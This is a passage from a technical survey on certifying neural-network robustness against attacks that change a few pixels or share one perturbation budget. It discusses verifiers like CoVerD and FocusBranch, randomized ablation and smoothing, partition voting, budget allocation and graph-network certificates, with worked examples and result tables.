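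One worked example uses an MNIST picture, a fully connected network and four changed pixels. The geometry has 292,561 points and the same number of blocks, each with 12,720 points. After deletion, a block contains 34 pixels on average. If every block had exactly 34 pixels and no set of four appeared in two blocks, 337,000 blocks would be needed, which is more than the geometry uses. Uneven sizes help because the number of sets of four in a block rises steeply with its size, so the larger blocks gain more sets than the smaller ones lose.

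CoVerD compared 50 geometries for this picture.

| | Chosen geometry | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Number of blocks | 292,561 | 137,561 |
| Average pixels per block | 34 | 41 |
| Share proved at that size | 94% | 66% |
| Predicted total time | 21 minutes | 28 minutes |

The alternative has fewer than half as many blocks, but so many of them would need splitting that the whole proof would take longer. CoVerD makes these predictions without constructing the blocks, by assuming that their sizes follow a normal distribution with the known average and variance. It then builds the blocks of the chosen geometry one at a time, because a full covering can be too large to store; one geometry in the experiments would have taken 124 gigabytes.

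The actual proof took 23.5 minutes on eight GPUs. It needed 659,326 checks, 44% on the original blocks and the rest on smaller ones, and did not use the mixed-integer solver.

On robust pictures, CoVerD was on average 1.3 times as fast as Calzone for k = 3, 2.8 times for k = 4 and 5.1 times for k = 5. It also proved some pictures robust to six changed pixels within 42 minutes. In harder tests with k = 5 or 6, it finished 73% of the cases within five hours.

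The work needed for a proof depends heavily on the network. With k = 5, proofs for a small convolutional MNIST network took about 1.7 million checks per robust picture and no calls to the exact solver. Proofs for a CIFAR-10 network of the same design took 5.8 million checks and about 1,900 calls to the exact solver per robust picture, even though k was only 3.

### Checking blocks with the top-k bound

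Calzone and CoVerD check each block as a box. To verify a block of 34 pixels, they must show that the network is safe even if all 34 change at once, although the attacker may change only four. In 2025, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen replaced this check with the top-k bound, applied to the pixels in the block. If all 34 pixels contribute equally to a neuron, the bound on the attacker's effect on that neuron falls from 34 contributions to four.

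A single check takes about as long as before, but larger blocks now pass, so the verifier needs fewer blocks. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen ran both versions on CoVerD's most challenging benchmarks, using the largest k for each network, and repeated each run with three random seeds. The new version was 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. It was sometimes slower, but only on pictures that both versions finished within minutes.

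### Letting some changes fall outside the block

In all these methods, a block has to contain every pixel that the attacker changes, so the verifier needs a huge number of blocks unless it can prove very large ones. Deng and colleagues relax this requirement in FocusBranch. They divide the attacks into groups called nodes, each described by a focus set S and a level l. Within a node, the attacker may change at most k pixels in total and at most k − l outside S, so an attacker who changes exactly k pixels must change at least l inside S.

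At level k, every changed pixel must lie in S, so the node is the same as a block in CoVerD. At level 0, the focus set has no effect, and the node contains every attack the count limit allows.

The paper's example has eight pixels, with k = 4, S = {1, 3, 7, 8} and l = 2. An attack on pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6 belongs to this node, because only 5 and 6 lie outside S. An attack on pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7 does not belong, because 2, 4 and 5 lie outside S.

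#### The bound for a node

The worst case of a linear function over a node still has a simple formula. We take the l largest contributions in S, then the k − l largest among all remaining pixels, whether or not they are in S.

Suppose pixels 1 to 8 can contribute 3, 9, 1, 8, 6, 5, 2 and 1. The two largest contributions in S come from pixels 1 and 7 and add up to 5. The two largest among the rest come from pixels 2 and 4 and add up to 17, so the bound is 22. The ordinary top-k bound uses pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6 and comes to 28, but the attack that reaches 28 is not in this node.

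The formula is exact. No contribution is negative, so the attacker can make all k changes without lowering the total, and at least l of the changed pixels are then in S. If these don't include the l pixels in S with the largest contributions, we can swap those in for other changed pixels in S without lowering the total. The condition on S then holds whatever the other k − l pixels are, so the attacker picks the remaining pixels with the largest contributions.

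FocusBranch uses this formula for every neuron as well as for the final margin. A smaller node therefore narrows the ranges throughout the network.

#### Two ways to split a node

When the bound fails to prove a node, FocusBranch splits the node in a way that depends on the size of S.

If S contains more than l pixels, FocusBranch covers it with smaller sets, so that every choice of l pixels from S lies in at least one of them. The level stays the same. In the example, each of the six pairs from {1, 3, 7, 8} lies in at least one of the sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}, so three nodes at level 2 replace the original one.

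If S contains exactly l pixels, it can't shrink further. FocusBranch then raises the level by one and creates a separate node for each pixel it could add to S. For example, the node with S = {1, 3} at level 2 becomes six nodes at level 3, one each for pixels 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Together they contain every attack in the original node, because an attack that changes a pixel outside {1, 3} belongs to the node that adds that pixel, and an attack confined to {1, 3} belongs to all six.

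This continues until the bounds have proved every node or the only unproved nodes are focus sets of exactly k pixels. Those nodes go to the mixed-integer solver, as in Calzone.

One proof at a low level can cover a very large number of attacks. The table shows this for an MNIST picture with k = 5, when the number of pixels in the focus set equals the level.

| Level | Number of such nodes | Sets of five pixels in each node |
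|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.4 × 10¹² |
| 1 | 784 | 15.5 billion |
| 2 | 306,936 | 79 million |
| 3 | 80 million | 304,590 |
| 4 | 15.6 billion | 780 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10¹² | 1 |

If the node with S = {1, 3} at level 2 is safe, no attack that includes both pixels can succeed. FocusBranch can then skip every later node whose focus set contains the pair. However, nodes at low levels leave the attacker more freedom, so the bounds are less likely to prove them safe.

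#### Where to start

The best starting level depends on the network and the image. FocusBranch tests random nodes of different sizes at every level to estimate how often the bound succeeds and how long it takes. For each possible starting level, it chooses the focus set sizes with the same kind of calculation as Calzone, and adds the expected time for later levels. It starts at the level with the lowest predicted total time.

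Deng and colleagues tested whether having both kinds of split helps, using a fully connected network with k = 5. With both, FocusBranch proved 61 of 70 candidates. It proved 49 when it always started at level 0 and could only add pixels, and 56 when it always started at level 5 and could only divide focus sets into smaller ones.

### How many pictures FocusBranch can prove

The full experiments cover 13 networks, of which ten classify MNIST pictures, two Fashion-MNIST and one CIFAR-10. Deng and colleagues used 100 pictures per network, but only ten each for the CIFAR-10 network and the largest MNIST network, which they tested only at k = 3. The time limit was 30 minutes per picture, or an hour for the largest network. They first removed pictures with known adversarial examples, most of which came from the σ-zero attack or from earlier verifiers.

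| k | Candidates | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by CoVerD with top-k bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 950 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

The original CoVerD, with box checks, proved 100 of the 740 candidates robust at k = 5. FocusBranch does slightly better than the top-k version for three or four pixels and much better for five or six.

These counts leave out pictures that the networks misclassified or that attacks had already broken. The 11 networks tested at k = 5 classified 1,100 pictures in total, counting each picture once per network. FocusBranch proved 58% of these safe, and 67% were candidates, so the share that is correctly classified and safe against five changed pixels lies between those figures. At k = 6, the range is much wider, from 33% to 59%.

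There is little evidence on CIFAR-10. The network classified nine of the ten pictures correctly, and five remained as candidates at k = 3. FocusBranch proved four of them robust. The attacks on CIFAR-10 networks described earlier could change 20 pixels, far more than this verifier can handle. Even three pixels in a colour picture involve nine values, and Deng and colleagues report that the bounds were so loose that the verifier relied heavily on the mixed-integer solver.

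The largest MNIST network has 34,688 neurons, while the others have at most 4,852. On this largest network, FocusBranch proved eight of the nine candidates robust at k = 3, in 13 minutes on average. Across all networks, it called the mixed-integer solver for only 7.4% of the pictures it proved robust.

The older approach, which gives the whole problem to the solver as a single mixed-integer problem, failed on convolutional networks but did better on fully connected ones. On those, it proved 1,245 cases over all four values of k, slightly more than the 1,235 proved by CoVerD with top-k bounds but fewer than the 1,599 proved by FocusBranch. It is therefore a reasonable baseline for small fully connected networks.

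### How much of the gain comes from the method

FocusBranch can check many nodes at once on a GPU, a technique called batching, while the CoVerD version checks one block at a time on each GPU. To separate this advantage from FocusBranch's other advantages, Deng and colleagues reran both programs on a single GPU without batching or any other parallel work. They used k = 5 and 6 for most networks and k = 3 for the largest MNIST network and the CIFAR-10 network.

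| Networks | FocusBranch | CoVerD with top-k bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 292 | 197 |
| Convolutional | 140 | 155 |
| All | 432 | 352 |

FocusBranch kept a clear lead on fully connected networks, so the lower levels help there. It fell slightly behind on convolutional networks, which suggests that most of its earlier lead came from batching.

This happens because convolutional layers have small windows, so each early neuron has only a few nonzero contributions. Below level k, the attacker can place at least one change anywhere, and the bound assigns it to the most harmful pixel in the window. With so few pixels, even one free change can be a large part of the total effect. But at level k, a focus set that misses the window leaves the neuron unchanged. The planner therefore almost always starts convolutional networks at level k, where FocusBranch works the same way as CoVerD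 with top-k bounds.

Small differences between the two programs' results mean little, because both programs choose their plans partly from measured running times. On one fully connected network without parallel work, FocusBranch proved robustness for 15 pictures and CoVerD for 18. In a repeat with the same settings, FocusBranch proved 18 and CoVerD 12. Deng and colleagues have since changed the planner, and in their tests it then chose the same plan each time.

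The results also depend on which networks are tested. Deng and colleagues trained five of the six fully connected networks to resist changes to a few pixels, using a method that makes robustness easier to prove. One of the five is a retrained version of the sixth. At k = 5, FocusBranch proved robustness for 61 of 70 candidates on the retrained version and 47 of 68 on the original.

FocusBranch can be slow to find attacks because it works through the nodes level by level, and it may take a long time to reach the small sets of pixels on which the mixed-integer solver would find an adversarial example. Running an attack first avoids much of this work and can expose errors in the verification software. Deng and colleagues left the auto_LiRPA library out of their comparison because it reported some pictures as robust despite known adversarial examples within the limit. The bound itself is sound,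 but the library's code for count limits assumes that inputs lie between 0 and 1, and some of the networks take inputs on a different scale.

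## What can be guaranteed by randomising or partitioning the input?

FocusBranch handled only three changed pixels on CIFAR-10, because it has to follow each change through the whole network. Another approach avoids this analysis by running a classifier many times, each time on a small part of the image, and using the most common answer as the prediction. An attacker who changes k pixels can affect only the runs that include at least one of them, and we can count those runs without knowing anything about the network.

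### Keeping a few random pixels

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) keeps m randomly chosen pixels out of d and blanks out the rest. A network trained on such images, called the base classifier, classifies the result. Let pᵢ(x) be the probability, over the random choice of pixels, that it assigns class i to image x. The smoothed classifier outputs the class with the largest pᵢ(x).

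Suppose x′ differs from x in k pixels, and apply the same random choice to both pictures. If the m kept pixels include none of the changed ones, the two blanked pictures are identical and get the same answer. The answers can differ only when the two sets of pixels overlap, which has probability

Δ = 1 − C(d − k, m)/C(d, m).

Here C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n, so the fraction is the share of choices that avoid all k changed pixels. No pᵢ can therefore rise or fall by more than Δ. If pᵢ(x) − Δ is above one half, class i keeps its majority however the attacker changes any k pixels. The winning class also stays ahead if it leads the runner-up by more than 2Δ, because it can lose at most Δ and the runner-up can gain at most Δ.

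For an MNIST picture, with d = 784 and m = 45, each pixel appears in 5.7% of the blanked pictures, and at least one of eight given pixels appears in 37.8% of them. A class that gets more than 87.8% of the votes therefore still wins after any change to eight pixels. The same calculation covers every set of eight pixels and applies to networks of any kind and size.

Keeping more pixels makes the base classifier more accurate but lets the attacker affect more of the votes. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on MNIST. The median in the table is the largest number of changed pixels for which at least half of all test pictures are both correctly classified and certified.

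| Pixels kept | Accuracy without attack | Share of votes needed for k = 8 | Median certified pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.9% | 59.8% | 0 |
| 20 | 90.3% | 68.8% | 3 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 87.8% | 8 |
| 100 | 98.8% | impossible | 4 |

With 45 pixels kept, even a unanimous vote can't certify more than 11 changed pixels, because Δ exceeds one half at 12. To certify against the 20 changed pixels that attacks on CIFAR-10 often use, the method could keep at most 34 of the 1,024 pixels. Keeping 75 gave 78.3% accuracy and a median certificate of seven pixels, while the same network design without smoothing reached 93.0% accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, keeping 1,000 of 50,176 pixels gave 61.0% accuracy and a median certificate of 16 pixels, compared with 76.2% accuracy for the unsmoothed network.

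Missing pixels need their own encoding so that the network can tell them from black ones. Levine and Feizi encode a grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a missing pixel as (0, 0), which no grey value produces. Encoding missing pixels as the average grey instead did little harm to the results, since few real pixels have exactly that value.

### The theorem is exact, but the votes are a sample

The bound Δ holds with certainty for the true probabilities pᵢ(x), but nobody can compute those because there are more than 10⁷³ ways to keep 45 of 784 pixels. Levine and Feizi use 1,000 random choices to identify the leading class and 10,000 more to find a lower limit on its share with 95% confidence. In the MNIST example, the leading class therefore needs about 8,840 of the 10,000 votes instead of 8,782. This sampling error is small, but each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. When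 Levine and Feizi repeated the calculation with 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, the median certificates on MNIST and ImageNet stayed the same.

The prediction is also an estimate, and the procedure abstains if the leading classes are too close to separate. With 45 pixels kept, it abstained on 0.45% of the MNIST images.

On 275 MNIST pictures, an attack that searches for a small set of pixels to change needed a median of 31 pixels to defeat this classifier, counting an abstention as a defeat. The median certificate covered changes to eight pixels, so the true median minimum lies between eight and 31.

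### Random values instead of blanks

In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) keep each feature with a fixed probability and otherwise replace it with a different value chosen at random. Every noisy picture can then come from either the original or the attacked picture, though with different probabilities, and the certificate is based on this.

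If randomisation keeps a binary feature with probability 0.8 and flips it with probability 0.2, an attacker who changes the feature can shift the probability of a set of outcomes by up to 0.6. A 90% vote can then fall to 60% at worst, although the argument used for blanks guarantees only 30%. In the worst case, the classifier answers correctly whenever the feature shows its original value, which accounts for 80%, and in half of the remaining cases, which adds 10%. After the attack, those two groups have probabilities of 20% and 40%, so the correct class still gets 60%. By the same calculation, the correct class keeps its majority if its vote before the attack was above 87.5%.

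When more features can change, Lee and colleagues sort the noisy pictures by how much likelier each is to arise from the original picture than from the attacked one, and count them in that order until they reach the vote share. The resulting guarantee is tight, meaning that no larger one is possible from the vote share alone. On MNIST pictures reduced to black and white, they certified 92.1% for one changed pixel and 77.4% for two. An exhaustive search over all such changes showed that the true figures were 95.4% and 92.6%.

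The gap exists because the certificate has to hold for every classifier with the same vote. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives this as the reason smoothing applies to any model without modification. Knowing more about the model can narrow the gap. For example, Lee and colleagues could compute the exact worst case for a decision tree that uses each feature at most once. On a set of molecules, the exact calculation and the general certificate differed by an average of 0.358 in predicted probability for one changed feature.

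Blanking nonetheless gave larger certificates than random replacement, with medians of eight pixels against four on MNIST and 16 pixels against one colour value on ImageNet. After random replacement, a network can't distinguish the original values from the random ones. Levine and Feizi compared the two schemes on ImageNet-sized pictures, using settings that require the same vote to certify one changed colour value. If all pictures were equally likely, blanking would preserve about 116,000 bits about the original and random replacement about 51,000.

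Newer work also uses random flips in classifiers that first predict human-readable concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) reports that flipping these concepts more often could reduce accuracy while increasing the number of changed concepts covered by the guarantee.

### Getting more from the same votes

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that the ablation certificate can hardly be improved for a single predicted class. A blanked picture that shows a changed pixel can come from only one of the two pictures, the original or the altered one, and every other blanked picture is equally likely under both, so the likelihood argument doesn't improve the certificate. Their formula rounds each probability to a multiple of 1/C(d, m), which makes almost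 no difference for pictures of this size.

Their certificates are larger mainly because they estimate the runner-up's share separately. Levine and Feizi's experiments required a majority, which is equivalent to assuming that a single rival gets all the votes the leader doesn't. For example, if "ship" gets 70% of the votes on a CIFAR-10 picture and "aeroplane" gets 10%, with 50 pixels kept, the majority rule certifies four changed pixels and the 60-point lead certifies seven, ignoring sampling error.

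On 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, the better estimates raised certified accuracy from 70.4% to 74.6% for one changed pixel and from 61.0% to 63.6% for five. Each certificate took 100,000 network runs. Jia and colleagues also converted L2 certificates, which come from adding Gaussian noise, into pixel counts. The converted certificates gave a certified accuracy of 11.8% for one pixel and 0% for four, because a single pixel can change a picture by √3 in L2.

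The same method can certify that the correct class stays among the top three. With five changed pixels, it certified this for 78.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 69.2% of ImageNet images.

### Separate models for separate pixels

Partitioning the features gives a guarantee without randomness. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, divide the features into non-overlapping groups, train a separate model on each, and take the class with the most votes. Each feature is used by only one model, so changing k features can alter at most k votes. A vote that switches from the winner to the runner-up reduces the winner's lead by two. The certified number of feature changes is therefore half the lead, rounded down, with the lead first reduced by one if a tie would go to the runner-up.

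With 115 models on CIFAR-10, each model gets eight or nine pixels. If 60 vote for "ship" and 31 for "aeroplane", no change to 14 pixels can alter the result. Running all 115 models gives the complete vote, so the result has no sampling error.

Hammoudeh and Lowd get larger certificates from a second round of voting. The first round picks the two leading classes, and in the second every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Models that first chose a third class now contribute to the lead. An attacker has to either overturn the second round or push the winner out of the top two in the first, and the certificate is based on whichever requires fewer changes.

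Each model does better when the pixels it receives are spread evenly over the image, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. On CIFAR-10, spreading the pixels evenly instead of grouping them at random raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points.

| Method | Data | Accuracy without attack | Median certified pixels | Network runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, Levine and Feizi | MNIST | 96.7% | 8 | 11,000 |
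| Ablation, Jia and colleagues' certificate | MNIST | 93.1% | 10 | 100,000 |
| Separate models, two rounds | MNIST | 87.2% | 12 | 60 |
| Ablation, Levine and Feizi | CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 7 | 11,000 |
| Ablation, Jia and colleagues' certificate | CIFAR-10 | 64.7% | 10 | 100,000 |
| Separate models, two rounds | CIFAR-10 | 62.4% | 13 | 115 |

The last two rows for each dataset come from Hammoudeh and Lowd, who tuned both methods for the largest median. When they set the separate models to certify a median of ten pixels, the same as ablation, accuracy was 96.1% on MNIST and 75.0% on CIFAR-10, so separate models were better on both counts. One reason may be that each model always gets the same pixels and can specialise in them, while ablation's single network must handle every possible selection.

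Certifying a CIFAR-10 picture took 7 milliseconds with separate models and 5.4 seconds with ablation. On a single machine, training the separate models took about ten times as long as training for ablation, but they can be trained in parallel. With 180 models, 41.6% of the test pictures were both correctly classified and certified against any change to 24 pixels, more than the 20 that the attacks described earlier could change.

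The same count covers an attacker who also tampers with the training data. If the intruder in the factory example controlled the three sensors while the system was collecting its training data, every training example may contain false readings. With separate models, those sensors still affect at most three votes, whereas ablation's guarantee assumes clean training data. In a test that predicted temperature from 128 features, counting predictions within 3 °C as correct, the median certificate was four features for separate models and one for ablation. The ablation classifier had to use linear models in this test, while the separate models were decision trees, but separate models kept their advantage when they were linear too.

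### Noise for a total budget

If the attacker has a total perturbation budget B, adding noise to every feature is a more natural defence than blanking pixels. Noise makes a change harder to detect the smaller it is, whereas under blanking a tiny change to a pixel counts as much as a large one.

Lee and colleagues derive the certificate for uniform noise, which adds to each feature a random number between −γ and γ. Moving a feature by |δᵢ| shifts its range of noisy values by the same amount, so a share |δᵢ|/(2γ) of the old range no longer overlaps the new one. Summed over all features, the part that no longer overlaps is at most B/(2γ), and the winner's share p can fall by no more than that. The winner keeps its majority if

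B < γ(2p − 1).

With γ = 3 and a 90% vote, the certificate covers total perturbations below 2.4. The same noise is almost useless against an L∞ attacker, who can shift every feature at once. On a CIFAR-10 image, the certified L∞ radius would be only 0.001 with the same vote, about a quarter of one step on the 256-level pixel scale.

Taking the valid range of pixel values into account makes the guarantee larger. The formula allows a single feature to move by 2.4, which is impossible if values lie between 0 and 1. With independent noise on each feature, the worst valid attack moves as many features as it can by the full distance of 1. If the total perturbation B is a whole number, the fraction of the noise distributions that no longer overlaps is 1 − (1 − 1/(2γ))^B. The same 90% vote then certifies a total of about 2.8.

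Laplace noise, which is usually small but occasionally large, gives a different formula. Its density at a distance z from the original value is proportional to e^(−|z|/λ), where λ sets the width. A total change of B can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(B/λ). The wrong classes together start with a share of 1 − p, and they stay below one half if

B < λ ln(1/(2(1 − p))).

A 90% vote with λ = 1 certifies a total of 1.6.

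*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) collects earlier CIFAR-10 results for both kinds of noise. These are the best figures it gives for standard smoothing, from networks trained on noisy images.

| Total budget | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy, Laplace noise | 60.4% | 38.8% | 17.0% | 7.1% |
| Certified accuracy, uniform noise | 69.8% | 59.4% | 43.7% | 29.2% |

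Networks trained without noise stayed near 10%, which is chance level with ten classes. An L1 certificate for a total perturbation of 3 covers every one-pixel attack, but it also covers many other perturbations. Ablation certified 74.6% against one changed pixel. An L1 certificate is a poor substitute for a count certificate when the attacker can set pixels freely.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* reports far higher figures for its own method, including 76.1% for a total perturbation of 3. The method uses a linear approximation of the network to estimate the effect of the noise, instead of relying on the usual number of noisy runs. The figures are guarantees for the real network only if the certificate accounts for the error of that approximation, so they don't belong in the same table.

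Certificates for total perturbation can also avoid sampling. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) computes every class's score exactly, using noise that isn't simply added to the features. It points out that the majority rule can't certify a picture whose leading class has less than half the votes, even if that class is far ahead. Exact scores for all classes remove this problem.

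In one simple scheme, each feature gets a random threshold from an interval of length 2γ that contains the range 0 to 1, and the network receives only whether the feature lies above or below it. A change of |δᵢ| affects what the network receives only if the threshold falls between the old and new values, which has probability |δᵢ|/(2γ). These probabilities can be added up even if the thresholds depend on one another, so one random number can set them all. For images with 256 levels per feature and γ = 3, about 1,530 values of that number cover every case, so the program can run them all and count the results exactly. However, the larger certificate of 2.8 relied on independent noise, so it doesn't carry over to this scheme.

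### Replaced and inserted words

Ablation works for text if the attacker replaces at most k words. Suppose a review has 100 words, the classifier sees ten randomly chosen words and their positions, and the attacker replaces three words in the review. At least one replaced word appears in 27.3% of the possible selections, so a class that wins more than 77.3% of them before the attack still has a majority afterwards.

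Inserted words break this scheme because they shift all later positions. Randomly deleting words and closing the gaps restores the guarantee. If each word is deleted with probability 0.9, three inserted words all disappear 72.9% of the time, and the remaining text then has the same distribution as if nothing had been inserted. The correct class therefore keeps at least 72.9% of its original vote share, so it keeps a majority if that share was above 68.6%. *AdaptDel* (2025) takes this approach with an adaptable deletion rate.

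*CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models, including on mathematical word problems, where changing one word can change the correct answer. It therefore selects perturbed versions that keep the original meaning. Every certificate of this type requires running the model many times, which takes a lot of computation for large models.

### Why these figures can't be set beside proofs about a fixed network

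An ablation certificate applies to the vote, whereas the proofs in the previous sections apply to an ordinary network that takes the whole image as input. *Position* (2025), a paper on what certified robustness means for security, describes smoothing as redefining the model and then certifying the new one. The certificate would still be valid even if changing a single pixel of the complete image changed the base network's answer.

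Fixed networks are also slower to certify than smoothed classifiers, but faster to use. At k = 5, Deng and colleagues needed an average of 75 seconds per proof for fully connected networks and 151 seconds for convolutional ones, and the proofs quickly become impractical as k grows. An ablation certificate for MNIST took Hammoudeh and Lowd 0.7 seconds, and the same votes give the guarantee for every k. But a smoothed classifier needs many runs for every prediction, certified or not, whereas a fixed network needs one. Smoothing also usually lowers accuracy on unattacked pictures.

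Comparing complete systems does make sense, using their accuracy, certified accuracy and the computation needed to run them, but the result depends on the dataset. Chiang and colleagues trained an MNIST network to improve its provable bounds and proved 86.8% of the pictures robust to ten changed pixels, with 95.2% accuracy and no voting. Ablation with Jia and colleagues' certificate certifies fewer than half of the pictures at 11 pixels. On CIFAR-10, the order is reversed. Chiang and colleagues proved 25.6% of the pictures robust to ten changed pixels, while separate models certified at least half of them for 13.

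## What changes when one budget is shared across several inputs?

When several pictures share one budget, whatever the attacker uses on one picture is no longer available for the others. An attacker who could fool the classifier on any single picture may therefore be unable to fool it on all of them. The proofs and certificates described so far don't account for this, because they treat each picture separately and allow the attacker the full limit on every one.

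### Two digits and one budget

In the two-digit task of Dvijotham and colleagues, a classifier reads two handwritten digits from MNIST and a program adds up the answers. If s is the true sum, the attacker wants to make the error

|label(x′ₐ) + label(x′_b) − s|

as large as possible, subject to ‖x′ₐ − xₐ‖ ≤ εₐ, ‖x′_b − x_b‖ ≤ ε_b and εₐ + ε_b ≤ B. The attacker chooses the split of B as well as the change to each picture.

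Dvijotham and colleagues tested one randomly chosen pair of digits on a network with two hidden layers, trained on adversarial images. For a range of budgets, they plotted an upper bound on the error, computed with their dual method, and a lower bound, found with an attack. They describe the result as tight, but one pair is weak evidence, and they don't detail how the method handles the split of the budget between the two digits.

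We can handle a shared budget B by running an ordinary verifier on each picture separately. For each wrong label, the verifier finds a radius within which that label cannot win. A pair of labels, one for each picture, is impossible if its two radii add up to more than B, and there are only 100 pairs to check.

Suppose the digits are 3 and 4 and B is 0.30. The verifier has ruled out 5 for the first digit up to a radius of 0.10 and 8 up to 0.20. For the second digit, it has ruled out 9 up to 0.15. Every other label above the true one needs more than 0.30. Reading the digits as 8 and 9 would make the sum 10 too high, but that needs at least 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35, which exceeds B. Reading them as 5 and 9 would make the sum 7 too high and needs at least 0.25, so the budget may allow it. The sum can be at most 7 too low, since no label is below 0. The error is therefore at most 7, while separate proofs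 that allow 0.30 for each picture only show that it is at most 10.

### The allocation problem

With more inputs, checking every combination takes too long. Let gᵢ(b) be the most damage the attacker can do to input i by spending b on it. The attacker wants to maximise

Σᵢ gᵢ(bᵢ), subject to Σᵢ bᵢ ≤ B.

Here is an example with two inputs and a budget of 3.

| Amount spent on the input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
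|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to input 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Damage to input 2 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The best split is two units on input 1 and one on input 2, for a total of 8. A greedy attacker, who puts each unit where it immediately adds the most damage, does much worse. The first two units go to input 2, for gains of 3 and 1.5, and the third goes to input 1 for a gain of 1, which brings the total to 5.5. The attacker misses the gain of 5 from putting two units on input 1 because the first of them adds only 1. A verifier that gives each input the full budget gets 6 + 4.5 = 10.5, which is a valid but loose upper bound.

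A dynamic program finds the exact answer. Let Fᵢ(b) be the greatest damage to the first i inputs with a budget of b, and let F₀(b) = 0. Then

Fᵢ(b) = max over c from 0 to b of [ Fᵢ₋₁(b − c) + gᵢ(c) ].

For 100 inputs and a budget of 50 units, this method takes about 130,000 additions, although there are roughly 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways to divide the budget. If a verifier supplies only upper bounds on the gᵢ, the method gives an upper bound on the total damage.

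If the budget B isn't a whole number, we can divide it into M equal steps and round each input's share up to the next step. The rounded shares of n inputs can add up to as many as M + n − 1 steps, so the program has to run with that larger budget to remain sound.

A Lagrangian bound avoids the table of budgets. It puts a price λ ≥ 0 on each unit and lets every input choose its own spending:

Σᵢ gᵢ(bᵢ) ≤ λB + Σᵢ max_b [ gᵢ(b) − λb ].

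This applies the idea behind the dual method to the budget instead of the network's equations. With a multiplier of 0 on the budget, the bound in the example is 10.5, the same as when each input gets the full budget. With a multiplier of 1 the bound falls to 8.5, and with a multiplier of 2 it is 8, which is exact.

The best penalty per unit of budget doesn't always give the exact maximum damage. If the budget in the example is 2, the attacker can do at most 5 damage, but no penalty gives a bound below 5.5. That bound counts 3 damage from one unit on input 2 and 2.5 from one unit on input 1, which is half the damage two units would do there. One unit on input 1 actually does only 1 damage. If each additional unit on an input added no more damage than the one before it, the greedy attack would be optimal and the best penalty would give the exact maximum for every whole-number budget.

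### How many predictions can change

The damage is often the number of wrong answers. Suppose four inputs need at least 3, 4, 4 and 8 changes before their predictions flip, and the attacker can make 8 changes in total. Any one prediction could flip if the attacker used all 8 changes on that input, so separate proofs at a budget of 8 guarantee none of the four. But flipping two predictions takes at least 7 changes and flipping three takes at least 11, so at least two of the four predictions will stay the same under any attack, although we can't say in advance which two.

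Sorting the inputs by how much of the budget each one needs is enough here because every flip counts the same. If some wrong answers did more damage than others, this would be the knapsack problem again, as it is when changes to different fields in a loan application use different amounts of the budget.

The advantage of treating the budget as shared grows with the number of inputs. Suppose an attacker can make 80 changes in total, and each of 1,000 inputs needs at least 8 changes before its prediction can change. Separate proofs guarantee nothing here, because they allow all 80 changes on every input. With the budget shared, at most 10 predictions can change, so at least 990 are safe. The network and the proofs for each input are the same in both calculations.

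### Graphs with a local and a global limit

In a graph, several inputs contribute to one prediction. In a citation network, for example, each node is a scientific paper, its features record which words it contains, and the edges are citations. A graph neural network predicts a paper's topic from its own words and those of nearby papers, so an attacker can change the prediction for one paper by editing another.

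*Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) limits the attacker to flipping at most k features at each node (the local limit) and at most B features in total (the global limit). The network has two layers that pass information along edges, so only nodes within two steps of the target node can affect its prediction.

The worst case of a linear score under both limits can again be found by sorting. We keep the k largest contributions at each node, pool them and add up the B largest. Suppose the contributions are 6, 5 and 4 at the first node, 3 and 2 at the second, and 2 and 1 at the third, with k = 2 and B = 3. The local limit removes the 4. The three largest left are 6, 5 and 3, so the worst case is 14. It would be 15 without the local limit and 19 without the global one.

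Zügner and Günnemann derive the same result from the dual problem, which assigns a multiplier to each limit. The global limit's multiplier is 3, the contribution of the last change the budget allows. The local limit also matters at the first node, where its multiplier is 2. The three units of global budget therefore add 9 to the bound, and the two units of local budget at the first node add 4. The largest contribution, 6, exceeds the sum of the two multipliers by 1, and this excess is also added. The bound is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, which is exact for this linear score.

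For these binary features, Zügner and Günnemann prove that their bound doesn't weaken when they allow fractional values and replace both limits on the number of changes with limits on the total change. The remaining looseness comes from the linear bounds on ReLU, as in the image verifiers.

They also trained networks to satisfy the bound at B = 12. The table gives the share of nodes whose predictions they could prove safe at that budget.

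| Citation network | Proved safe, ordinary training | Proved safe, robust training | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 17% | 76% | 67% before, 68% after |
| Cora-ML | 54% | 91% | 83% before and after |
| PubMed | 15% | 63% | 86% before and after |

With ordinary training, the low figure for Citeseer is mostly due to nodes that could be attacked rather than to a weak verifier, since Zügner and Günnemann found successful attacks on about two thirds of the nodes. The local limit was 1% of the features, or about 37 words on Citeseer and 28 on Cora-ML, so it had no effect on those two networks at a global budget of 12. It mattered only on PubMed, where it was 5.

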